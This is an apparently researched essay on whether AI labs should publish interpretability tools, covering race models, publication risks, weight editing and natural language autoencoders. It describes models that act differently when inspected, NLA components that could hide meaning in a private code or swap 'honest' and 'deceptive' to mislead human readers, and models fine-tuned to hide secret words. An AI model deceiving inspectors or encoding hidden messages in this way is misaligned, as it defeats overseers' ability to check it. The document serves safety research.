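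In Gan's model, limits on speed matter more than better safety research. If the labs shared one rule, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, take 69 months, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. If one lab adopted this pace alone, its rivals would cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%. Publishing could also slow the race if the labs published their capability findings. If every lab released these at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the joint pace. Sharing a safety tool would not have this effect, because it doesn't change the reward for finishing first.

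These figures depend on simplifications in the model. Its labs cannot choose how much safety research to do, and they set their speed once instead of reacting to each other. The model leaves out their income from customers along the way and the losses a catastrophe would cause to everyone outside the three labs. It also raises the yield for all labs equally, so none of its labs corresponds to the fifth developer that refuses the tool.

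In both models, every firm receives the safety progress, so the effects they describe add to the adoption problem. In the earlier example, five developers each start at 2%. If all of them adopted the tool and then lost 30% of the gain by speeding up, their combined risk would be about 4.3%, compared with 3.6% if one refused the tool and nobody sped up.

### How much of the risk the leading labs cover

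Defenders of the best-shot view can reply that the industry does not resemble a group of five equally dangerous developers. A few labs train the most capable models, and a weaker model can probably do less damage. Blomquist and colleagues allow that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. If the leading labs create nearly all the danger, other developers' failure to adopt the tool matters much less.

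The two-stage model supports this. Suppose four leading labs each have a 2% yearly risk, and a fifth developer, well behind them, has 0.2%. With no adoption, the combined risk is 7.9%. If the four leaders adopt the tool, it falls to 1.8%, and the fifth developer's adoption would lower it by only another 0.2 percentage points. Persuading the four leaders through conversations between people who know each other's work might therefore reduce the risk almost as much as a treaty would.

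Whether the real fifth developer is at 0.2% or 10% depends partly on how far behind it is. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each model's score on a capability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

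Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds about the same gap based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers cannot prepare for them. All these comparisons use released models, so the true gap would be longer if labs had stronger models in-house earlier, as they may have.

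So the leaders are three to ten months ahead. How much protection that lead gives depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from being first, with capabilities nobody has handled before, adoption by the leaders addresses most of it. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, and the danger ends when a lab finishes with its AI still under control, perhaps because that AI can help keep its successors safe. A developer several months behind would contribute little to the danger.

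If the danger comes from a certain level of capability, no matter who reaches it, a careful lab's lead only postpones the problem. An open-weight model would match a dangerous model built by that lab this spring by the following winter at the latest. The developer of the open-weight model might not have run the tool. Even if it had, others could download the model and retrain it, and the earlier check would reveal little about the altered version.

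On this second view, the lead is the time available for safety tools to spread from the leading developers to the rest. Training from human feedback made products better, yet it took at least a year after OpenAI published it to become a practical necessity. A quarter of a century passed between Volvo's first cars with seat belts and New York's law requiring people to wear them. An interpretability tool that doesn't increase sales would have to spread faster than either to reach the trailing developers before they caught up with today's frontier.

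## The case for keeping some interpretability results private

Optimists and critics of the best-shot view both want a good interpretability tool to spread quickly. Some safety researchers are more cautious because they think publishing certain results would add more danger than it removed. Few of them want to keep everything secret, and they disagree mainly about which results a lab should publish and who should see the rest.

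### How publication could do harm

The most common argument is that people who understand a machine can improve it. If researchers work out which parts of a model do a task well and which get in the way, other developers can use that knowledge to build stronger models. This would increase the danger even from developers that never use the safety tool the research was meant to produce.

Interpretability results could also be misused. Knowing how a safeguard works inside a model can help a developer strengthen it, but could help someone else weaken it. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can inspect and change its internals.

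Publication may also make methods for detecting bad behaviour less reliable. Developers train models on public text, which includes research papers. A model that has learned how developers look for hidden aims might behave differently under inspection, so passing a check would be weaker evidence of good behaviour. Public benchmarks may have a similar problem, since open-weight models trail closed ones by more when the test questions are private. Tools that read activations may be less affected than tests of behaviour, since a model would have to change its internal computation as well as its answers, but how much less is uncertain.

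These arguments apply to different results. A general finding about how models work could help developers build more capable models without exposing any detection method. A narrow lie detector could become less useful once published, even if it doesn't improve anyone's model.

### The debate in 2023

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a neural network has learned. In 2023, people in the field argued over whether to keep publishing this research. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, concluded that no single answer fits all the work. They recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers would first show work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely.

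Hobbhahn and Chan thought that studies of particular networks had so far led to very few capability gains, since most advances had come from high-level ideas plus trial and error. But they argued that a tool's power to improve models is probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, so the lack of gains might only mean that the tools were still poor. They also warned that a few publishing decisions would account for most of the impact, and that five harmless minor papers would be little evidence that a major one was safe to publish.

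If they are right about proportionality, the breakthrough that could protect everyone is also the riskiest one to publish. A respondent to their essay who signed only as Lucius thought researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2, and expected such knowledge to bring massive capability gains too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long publicly supported interpretability research, shared this concern about success. He wanted researchers to stop publishing once they understood AI systems well enough to advance the frontier. Soares told Hobbhahn and Chan that, given "magic coordination powers", the ideal would be a large community that shared its findings freely among members, kept them from outsiders, and promised not to use them for capabilities until humanity understood intelligence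 much better.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy because researchers were still bad at interpreting models and the field needed many more people, including academics who cared mostly about capabilities. Nanda thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish, since most work that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper made a similar point and added that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Rivals gain little capability from such techniques.

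Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, asked more broadly how alignment work could backfire. They described four problems:

- Relative progress: the work speeds up capabilities more than safeguards.
- False sense of security: people skip other precautions because they believe a system is safe.
- Dangerous valley: a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.
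- Bad principal: a system becomes better at obeying somebody who wants to do harm.

The dangerous valley exists because a developer bears only part of the loss from an accident. Suppose a release would earn a developer 10, and an accident would cause society a loss of 100, of which the developer would bear 20. At a 60% chance of an accident, the developer's expected loss is 12, so it holds the model back. If an interpretability tool helps cut the chance to 40%, the developer's expected loss falls to 8, so it releases the model. Society then gains 10 but has an expected loss of 40, so it would have been better off without the tool.

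As for bad principals, Guest and colleagues quote an outside tester of an early GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. The tester found that the model did its best to satisfy any request, however heinous. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a less scrupulous developer could stop training at the same point.

Guest and colleagues doubted that it mattered much if alignment work accidentally produced capability insights, because so many people were already trying to build more capable systems. They still ranked relative progress first among the four problems, partly because safer systems are also more useful and earn money that developers can spend on the next generation.

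### The safety-capability paradox

In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues named this tension the "safety-capability paradox", meaning that safety measures often require sophisticated technical capabilities to implement, so a developer can hardly advance one without the other. They use interpretability as an example because improving it might strengthen oversight and also make riskier applications possible.

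Yet they also count "transparency tools for auditing and explaining AI behavior" as work that developers can clearly separate from capabilities, and in their conclusions they name interpretability tools as separable. They classify alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI as entangled with capabilities, and they list evaluation frameworks in both categories.

The two statements are compatible if they refer to different products of the same research. A finished tool for detecting when a model seems to be lying may do little to help a rival build a better model. The research behind the tool might explain how models plan or store facts, which could help a great deal. A lab therefore has to judge each result separately instead of setting one publishing policy for all interpretability work.

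Blomquist and colleagues add a political risk, "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability advances as safety work. A lab is tempted to do this when a result could be described as either.

### Capability gains so far

The best-known older case concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a model that complete repeated patterns. If A came before B earlier in a text, induction heads predict B when A appears again. The designers of two new architectures, H3 and Hyena, credited this work as an inspiration. In a passage that Guest and colleagues quote, Hyena's designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without such research.

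Both architectures offered a substitute for attention that needs less computation. Attention's computation grows with the square of a text's length *n*, while that of H3's substitute grows with *n* log *n*. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 words multiplies the computation for attention by 1,024 and for the substitute by about 48.

The claim of inspiration holds up, but the claim of a large capability gain is weaker. In 2023 interpretability researchers knew of no leading model that had benefited. Some released models have since adopted more efficient forms of attention, including Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which uses one in some of its layers. But many groups wanted more efficient attention anyway, so its adoption does not show that interpretability sped up its development.

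*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits years of study of unusually large values inside models and of "attention sinks" (words that draw a model's attention whatever their meaning) with "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay acknowledges that much of this study was informal, and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Some interpretability researchers, then, are deliberately trying to make models better.

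In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B directly, without the usual training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra needed 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service outage.

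The small model's main fault was that it got stuck. On 93% of the problems it repeated itself until it reached its length limit. The prompt to Astra mentioned looping as a possible fault but gave no remedy, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, point out. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction in the model's activations, *u*, that went with looping. It then chose 64 columns in a weight matrix in each of two layers. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, give the edit as a formula, in which *W* stands for the chosen columns:

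*W* → *W* − 6*u*(*u*ᵀ*W*)

These columns add *u*ᵀ*W* along the looping direction *u*. Because *u* has length 1, the edit changes that amount to *u*ᵀ*W* − 6*u*ᵀ*W* = −5*u*ᵀ*W*, so the columns now add five times as much in the opposite direction. After the edit, only 33% of answers ran into the limit.

Interpretability played a part in this. Activation steering is an established technique that involves finding a meaningful direction in a model's activations and shifting them along it. Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is a special case of this technique. They improved the edit further by training a component that sets the size of the shift.

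But most of the gain was available without interpretability. Yang and colleagues scored 48.6% by switching off the model's reasoning mode, without changing any weights. That recovered 93% of the improvement they measured when they ran Astra's edit themselves. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), ordinary gradient training of 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the model's score to between 51.4% and 58.1% by adjusting only the output stage.

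The edit also gave the model few new abilities. Yang and colleagues looked at problems on which the unedited model always looped. Of the edited model's correct answers to such problems in MATH-500, 97.7% were to ones the unedited model could also solve under different settings. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, neither Astra nor Claude achieved a meaningful improvement. Nathan Barry (2026) reports in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not supply a missing one.

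That limit may not last. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote 20-digit multiplication into two small models without training them. The edited models scored 100% on lengths that the agent had not been able to practise on. The practical value is small because a pocket calculator does the same job, and it is unclear what interpretability research contributed, but the ability was new to the models.

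The MIT study is also a good example of entanglement, because the same skill in reading networks helped find a bad trait in one model and raise another's test score. Besides repairing Qwen, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of a small model someone had trained to flatter its users. According to Kundu, Astra failed in all four attempts when it saw only the weights, but picked the right version in all three pairs when it could also read attention patterns. In Kundu's replication, Claude succeeded from the weights alone in all six attempts.

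Yang and colleagues list four more methods from 2025 and 2026 that steer activations or edit weights to shorten or adjust a model's reasoning. So interpretability now helps to improve models, but the documented gains are mostly repairs to small models. Little has been published about gains in the most capable models, but that is only weak evidence that none exist, because labs have commercial reasons to keep such gains private.

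### What secrecy would cost

One argument against keeping results private is that interpretability adds little to the much larger body of capability research. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, helping the smaller group does more for relative progress. This is persuasive for ordinary results, but less so for a rare, deep insight that many capability researchers could use at once.

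Secrecy also slows outside checking, which proved valuable for the Qwen edit. Takehi and colleagues released their logs with the post on 2 November. By the end of the month, at least five other teams or individuals had examined the edit. They reproduced the gain, found simpler ways to get it, and showed that it was mostly not new reasoning ability. Kundu's ten experiments, which covered the whole study, cost $83.38 in Claude usage fees. Safety tools need such scrutiny even more, because a developer that trusts a faulty lie detector may release a dangerous model.

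Another reply, which a commenter quoted from the blogger 1a3orn, is that interpretability may progress more through thousands of small improvements to shared software than through one great insight. Secrecy would then keep the tools poor. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everybody could look inside their own models fairly easily. If 1a3orn is right, interpretability is a better-shot good, and keeping the leader's work private also loses the followers' contributions.

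A lab can also publish in stages or share results only with selected people. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with those working on safeguards, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They concede that this makes a finding harder to scrutinise and build on, and that it will often be the wrong choice. Blomquist and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, or disclosure rules that protect sensitive details while letting the main methods spread. An intermediary could, for example, run a private detection tool on other developers' models and give them only the results.

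Each arrangement depends on who is included. Developers would have to give an intermediary white-box access to their models, which they may refuse for commercial reasons or because the intermediary is based in a rival country. The least careful developer is probably the least likely to earn a closed community's trust, so selective release works best where a few leading labs create most of the danger.

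### Weighing safety against capability

A lab can compare the danger that a result would remove at other developers with the danger it would add. As before, let *X* be the share of accident risk that a method can remove and *a* the average extent to which the other developers adopt it. Let *g* be the proportion by which publication raises their remaining risk, through added capability or misuse. If they all start with the same risk, publication makes them safer when

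(1 + *g*)(1 − *aX*) < 1, or equivalently *g* < *aX* / (1 − *aX*)

Suppose a method removes 80% of the risk from each developer that uses it. If half of the other developers use it, publication helps unless it also raises the group's remaining risk by more than two-thirds. If only a tenth use it, an increase of about 9% would cancel the benefit.

The calculation for a detection tool needs one more term, because publishing the tool may make it less effective for its discoverer as well. The table again uses five developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and adds up their individual risks. One of the five has made the discovery and uses it. The figures are invented and leave out the discoverer's own capability gain, which is the same whether or not it publishes.

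| Result | Assumed effect of publication | Risk if private | Risk if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection tool that removes 80% of risk | Two others adopt it; exposure lowers 80% to 60%; *g* is 1% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| The same tool | Nobody else adopts it; exposure lowers 80% to 60%; *g* is 1% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Training method that removes 30% of risk | All four others adopt it; *g* is 10% | 9.4% | 7.6% |
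| The same method | All four others adopt it; *g* is 60% | 9.4% | 10.4% |

Whether to publish the detection tool depends mostly on how many developers would use it. Sharing it privately with the same two developers would be better than publishing it, because the tool would keep its full strength and the total would fall to 5.2%. Publishing is better if it persuades all four developers to use the tool, because the total would then fall to 4.0%, even though the published version is weaker.

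Whether the lab should share the training method depends on the size of the capability gain. Developers readily adopt methods that improve their products, as they did with training from human feedback, so a modest gain can help spread the safety benefit. When *g* is 60%, even selective sharing does harm, because each recipient's risk rises by 12%. The lab would then do better to keep the method private or look for a version without the part that adds capability.

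Estimating *g* is the hard part. Before deciding whether to publish a result, a lab could ask a small trusted group to try to improve a model with it. The lab should count only the gains that others could not get as easily another way. Astra's edit was fairly safe to publish by that standard, since anyone could get most of the improvement in Qwen's mathematics by changing a setting.

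## Does a tool built at one lab work on other developers' models?

A lab that publishes an interpretability tool can share the method, the code or the trained tool. The method is usually described in a paper, and the code applies it to whatever model the user chooses. The trained tool, such as the fitted weights of a probe, is the result of running the code on one particular model. Other developers can use the method and the code on their own models, but a trained tool seldom works on any model except the one it was trained on, so most adopters have to train a new one.

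### Why a trained tool fits one model

Each model settles during training on its own way of using the numbers in its activations. Two models can give the same answers while storing the same fact in quite different patterns. Suppose a layer of one model multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*. Another model could rotate every activation by *R* and use the matrix *WR*⁻¹ instead. The results would be identical, because

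(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

A probe built for the original model would still fail on the rotated one. Suppose activations are only two numbers long, and lying adds (1, 0) to them in the original model. If *R* is a quarter turn, lying adds (0, 1) in the rotated model. A probe with weights (1, 0) then outputs 1 for a lie in the original model and 0 for the same lie in the rotated one. Real models also differ in their number of layers and the length of their activations, so often the probe could not run at all.

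An adopter therefore needs white-box access to its own model and has to retrain the tool on that model. The main exception is a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained a little further. It starts from the original model's weights and keeps most of its internal patterns, so a tool trained on the original may still work.

| What the lab shares | What another developer can do with it | What the developer must still supply |
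|---|---|---|
| The idea | Write its own version | Programming, computing power, white-box access |
| The code | Train the tool on its own model | Computing power, white-box access, settings that suit its model |
| The trained tool | Read the same model or a close relative straight away | White-box access to that model |

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a good test case because Anthropic published the idea, the code and several trained examples on the same day, 7 May 2026. An NLA turns an activation into a few short passages of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which researchers call the target. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in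 *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain the training, which goes as follows:

1. They run text through the target and record its activations at one layer, in the middle or later part of the model.
2. They give the two copies a warm start. An unprepared verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation in the place where a word should be. So another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The verbaliser practises producing the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor practises the reverse.
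3. They insert an activation *h* into a fixed prompt, and the verbaliser writes several candidate descriptions of it.
4. The reconstructor reads each description and produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
5. In the basic form of the method, each description earns the reward −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser likelier to write the kind of description that earned more, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates.

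The last three steps repeat many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start alone usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Each gain takes longer than the last, since the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

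### Why accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor does, not on whether the description is true or even in English. The two copies could therefore develop a private code that no person could read. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training then penalises it for moving far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

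A readable description can still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. For example, the verbaliser could write "honest" wherever it should write "deceptive" and the reverse, and the reconstructor could swap the words back before making its estimate. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but anyone who read the descriptions would draw the wrong conclusion. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA off with implausible claims. That NLA reached nearly the same score as a standard one, with about a tenth as many plausible claims.

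In practice, NLAs usually fail by confabulating, or inventing details that roughly fit the theme. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. A description with the right theme probably brings the reconstruction close to the true activation, so a wrong detail adds little error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that an invented detail about the text is easy to check against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check.

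Because Anthropic released trained NLAs, Denamganaï could test how far people can rely on them. For each conversation with Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-12B, one model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A second model, the judge, tried to pick out the true account. On a scale where 0% is guessing without evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA's descriptions, compared with between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing which account was true.

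### What Anthropic released and what an adopter must do

Anthropic released the training code, an online demonstration and trained NLAs for four open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each NLA reads a single layer. The trained NLAs are in *NLA Models*, a collection posted by kitft. According to kitft's page for the Qwen verbaliser, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the verbaliser was trained on two public datasets and has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

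Anthropic did not publish the NLAs for Claude, which it had used in safety audits before releasing two of its models. A verbaliser is a modified copy of its target, so publishing Claude's would have meant publishing a model very close to Claude. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method on open models but cannot check most of what Anthropic reports about its own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that one behaviour they studied in Claude Opus 4.6 does not seem to recur when the model is used through its public interface.

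A rival lab that wanted an NLA for its own model would have to:

- record activations and choose a layer, which matters because on one test model an NLA two-thirds of the way through missed a concept that another, just before the midpoint, picked up
- have a capable model write the warm-start summaries, for which the paper supplies the prompt
- train the verbaliser and the reconstructor, each of them about as demanding to train as the model itself for the same amount of text
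- check the results against other methods, since the score does not show whether the descriptions are true

The paper gives training time and hardware only for Gemma-3-27B. Reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. *Position*, a policy paper by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), uses a cloud price that works out at $12.29 per chip-hour, which would make the bill about $7,000. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, an NLA for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $260,000. The real figure could be several times higher, because larger models may need longer training and this estimate leaves out the warm start and the staff. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the process may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, although they completed it for Opus 4.6.

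Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it reads, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that roughly the practical limit. A developer can read a sample of activations instead, but a sample can miss an important passage. In one set of tests, the researchers read 50 activations per transcript, which needs only about 25,000 tokens.

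### Reusing a trained NLA on altered copies

An auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model than the original, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, and training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit. The paper therefore tried existing verbalisers on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three of these copies of one base model were given the same text, the verbaliser gave a different answer for each. The text alone could not explain the differences, so the verbaliser must have picked up something that fine-tuning had changed.

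Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the four released NLAs on 20 secret-word models for each base model. Reconstruction was nearly as accurate on lightly fine-tuned models as on the originals, except for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, where it was noticeably worse. They also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the models, the description included the secret word. The NLAs did less well with models whose training on a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice, had made them misbehave more widely. The NLAs detected this misbehaviour better than a method that used only the outputs, but not as well as the best tools for comparing models.

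Anthropic's experience with Claude is similar. Its researchers usually train an NLA on an early version of a model, and it appears to work on other versions too, though they say they did not study this carefully.

One NLA for a popular open-weight model could therefore serve everyone who fine-tunes that model. This may be the cheapest way to reach small developers, including careless ones that would never train an NLA themselves. But a shared NLA does not help developers that train their own models from scratch, and someone has to train a new one for each new generation of open models. Alibaba, for example, has released several versions of Qwen since Qwen2.5.

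### Who else has trained NLAs

Outsiders have filled part of that gap. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder, a contributor to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports training an NLA for a newer Alibaba model. Its FVE rose from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps, in the same range as Anthropic's own NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) followed the original recipe on Qwen3-8B, though this is not a fully independent replication because one of its authors, Dan Mossing, also worked on the original paper.

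*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a less favourable result for NLAs on Qwen, Gemma and the Swiss model Apertus. Under the standard training method, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but they also contained more and more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The difference may come from the models, the length of training or the way each team counted errors. The paper also proposes a remedy, Flow-NLA. Many activations can fit the same description, so Flow-NLA rewards the verbaliser for describing that whole range well instead of for matching a single activation. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation.

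*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses false descriptions in another way, on Llama and Mistral models. One component turns an activation back into text, and a separate model answers questions using only that text, so a reader can check each answer against it.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a design similar to Anthropic's in 2023, and Chalnev independently built a closely related system at about the same time as Anthropic. Other researchers would probably have developed something like an NLA before long without Anthropic. Anthropic's largest contributions were showing that the method works on a frontier model and releasing working code.

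Most of these studies include Chinese models, so the method works on them, and since the code is public, Chinese labs face no obvious technical barrier to using it. But outsiders can train an NLA on any open-weight model, so their work on Qwen does not show that Alibaba runs one before a release.

### What the Jacobian lens computes

Moving some tools to a new model takes far fewer resources. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced one of them, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, on 6 July. It lists words that an activation makes the model more disposed to say, either immediately or later.

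In its last step, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix, *W*ᵤ, to score every token in the vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies that step directly to activations from earlier layers. It works poorly early in the model, where activations store information in a different form. The J-lens converts the activation into the form the final layer uses before applying that step.

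The conversion comes from rates of change. Suppose that raising the seventh number in an activation by 0.01 raises the third number in the final activation by 0.02. The rate is 2, and it goes into row 3, column 7 of a table. The full table of rates is a Jacobian matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind the announcement, averages this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer ℓ:

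*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ℓ

Reading an activation then takes two multiplications, with a rescaling step between them:

scores = *W*ᵤ · norm(*J*ℓ *h*ℓ)

The lens outputs the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging is essential because the rates in any single prompt mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how it is using that word in that prompt, and averaging keeps only the general part. In one example, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

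The lens can list only single tokens, so it misses any idea that takes several tokens to express. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model. Like an NLA, a fitted lens is specific to the model it was fitted to.

Fitting a new lens is quick, however. Anthropic gave an advance draft of the paper to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reviewed it for the collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the results on Qwen3.6-27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. They also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B with only four prompts, and it gave reasonable results on a quick check. The fitting took about an hour on eight H200 chips, or about 8 chip-hours, while an NLA for a model one-fifteenth of the size took 576. Nanda considered the lens worth replicating on Gemini,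 Google's closed model. If Google does so, a direct competitor of Anthropic will have adopted the method from a paper and free code.

*JLence* is a version of the tool that its author wrote from the published description alone, after finding no public code. The author ran it on a single Apple computer with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters.

One attempt failed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested on OpenAI's small model from 2019. The author fitted the J-lens on 30 passages, and using 150 hardly changed the result. The set-up may have contained a mistake, or the smallest models may not keep the kind of information that the lens reads.

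### From the J-lens to the J++ lens

The first major improvement to the J-lens came from outside Anthropic. Researchers compute a J-lens by working backwards from the last layer, so errors build up on the way to the early ones. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces the R-lens, which leaves out some of the terms that cause these errors. For example, it treats the factor that rescales each activation as a constant. The changes affect only the backward calculation, so the model's outputs stay the same, and the extra computation is negligible. Camila Blank, who had worked on the replication with Nanda, hosts the files on a page called *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

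The R-lens's developers tested it on questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", a model has to get from sushi to Japan and from Japan to Tokyo. The R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. The developers also deleted the pattern that each lens associated with the intermediate answer. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell most when they deleted the R-lens's pattern, which suggests that the models were using it. The R-lens was no better than the J-lens on the smallest models. Its advantage grew with model size and was greatest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters.

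In October 2026, work supported by Anthropic built in turn on the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde had developed in an Anthropic fellowship programme. It includes the R-lens's changes and adds two more. First, it sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices, giving little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. Second, it filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They released the code, the fitted lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

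About three months after publishing the J-lens, Anthropic had a better version, partly through work it had not funded, and had learned that the method works on other companies' models with quite different designs. This fits the "better-shot" pattern and gives a lab a selfish reason to publish.

The case is encouraging but probably not typical. The J-lens takes so little compute that a few people can improve it in weeks, whereas improving an NLA means training large models repeatedly. Anthropic also made the exchange easier by sending out a draft early and by having a fellow who could build on the responses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present their results as preliminary, and their tests measure how well a lens finds steps in a model's reasoning, not whether it catches a model with a hidden aim. Competitors can use the J++ lens as freely as Anthropic can, so the improved tool gives Anthropic no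 advantage over them.

### Shared infrastructure

Several public projects save developers from building these tools from scratch. The website Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone try NLAs in a browser and submit ones they have trained. It also provides ready-made J-lenses, which it fitted with Anthropic's library, according to *jacobian lens*. Other people publish lenses too. For example, *jspace lenses* offers them for five open-weight models, including some from Google's Gemma 4 family.

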